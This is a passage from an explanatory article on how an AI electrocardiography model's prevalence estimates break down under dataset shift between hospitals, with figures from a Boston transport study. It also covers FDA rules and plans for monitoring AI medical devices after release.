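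In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) published figures that allow part of this test, although for electrocardiograms (ECGs) and not images. They applied EchoNext-Mini, a model developed at a New York hospital, without retraining to past records of 45,878 patients in Boston. The model gives a score for each of 11 heart conditions and one for having any of them. Heart ultrasounds done after the ECGs supplied the true labels for all the patients.

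The scores for single conditions were far too high. The average score for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was 40%, but only 5.1% of the patients had it. The move to Boston did not cause this, because the average score was already 34% on the model's own test set, where the true prevalence was 5.3%. The average score for having any of the conditions was much closer to the true prevalence, at 44.4% against 47.2%.

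The researchers then multiplied each patient's odds by the odds of the condition in the training data, which is the usual adjustment for a model trained at 50% prevalence. If 5% of the training cases have a condition, a score of 40% becomes 3.4%. The adjustment largely removed the overestimates without using labels from Boston. But it used the class frequencies from the training data, so the result shows only that a correction without local labels can work when prevalence is similar in both places. It does not show that a new prevalence can be estimated from the classifier's outputs.

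The published averages suggest that they would have been misleading here. Under label shift, the average score changes by the change in prevalence multiplied by the gap between the average scores of ill and healthy patients. That gap is less than 1, so prevalence must have changed by more than the average score did. For three of the conditions, this gives the following minimum estimates for Boston:

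| Condition | True prevalence, New York → Boston | Average score, New York → Boston | Minimum estimate for Boston under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pumping of the left ventricle | 17.7% → 16.0% | 35.4% → 39.9% | 22.2% |
| Aortic stenosis | 5.3% → 5.1% | 34.3% → 40.4% | 11.4% |
| Weak right ventricle | 7.7% → 5.8% | 32.9% → 35.6% | 10.4% |

In all three cases, the average score rose although prevalence fell. Soft BBSE, using the New York test set as its source data, would have estimated an increase in prevalence in each case.

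The label shift assumption probably failed for several reasons. The Boston patients were older, with a median age of 68 compared with 64. The Boston records lacked the atrial rate, one of the model's inputs, so the model received a zero in its place for every patient. Some of the diagnostic definitions also differed slightly. The model still ranked patients almost as well as before on the first condition, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.835 compared with 0.852. Good ranking at a new hospital therefore does not guarantee that the outputs will give the right prevalence.

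### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many of these classifiers as medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, on the expectation that it will stay largely the same afterwards. Manufacturers must report adverse events, but if a classifier's positive results become less reliable because a disease is now rarer, this may never cause an event that anyone recognises as a fault.

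Evidence from before release is often limited too. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials. Only three devices had studies that measured outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. In it, the FDA advises that, in general, "manufacturers should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", as quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, later said the agency was reviewing comments on the draft before issuing a final version, according to MedTech Dive.

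The FDA finalized its guidance on *predetermined change control plans* for AI devices in August 2025. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and how it will assess them. It can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device remains safe and effective. A rule for recalibrating scores when prevalence changes seems to suit such a plan, though the manufacturer would have to explain how it will find out the new prevalence and check the recalibrated scores.

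In September 2025, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* asked manufacturers, hospitals and the public how they measure the performance of AI devices in use. It covers performance measures, data sources and what should trigger a closer evaluation, and was open until 1 December 2025. It mentions "detecting changes in input and output" as one way to identify falling performance. It is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA would accept an estimate made without labels as evidence that a device still works. Output monitoring fits most easily under the question about triggers, where an alarm would lead a manufacturer to collect labels rather than rely on the alarm alone.

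Later steps have not settled the matter. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has told the FDA to identify any new legal powers it needs to oversee how AI devices perform after release. In August 2026, the FDA again asked for views on monitoring in a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026).

The FDA has also hired ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use, as ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop a method for following devices over time. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable. He advised hospitals to decide before they introduce a device how they will detect failures and who has the authority to switch it off.
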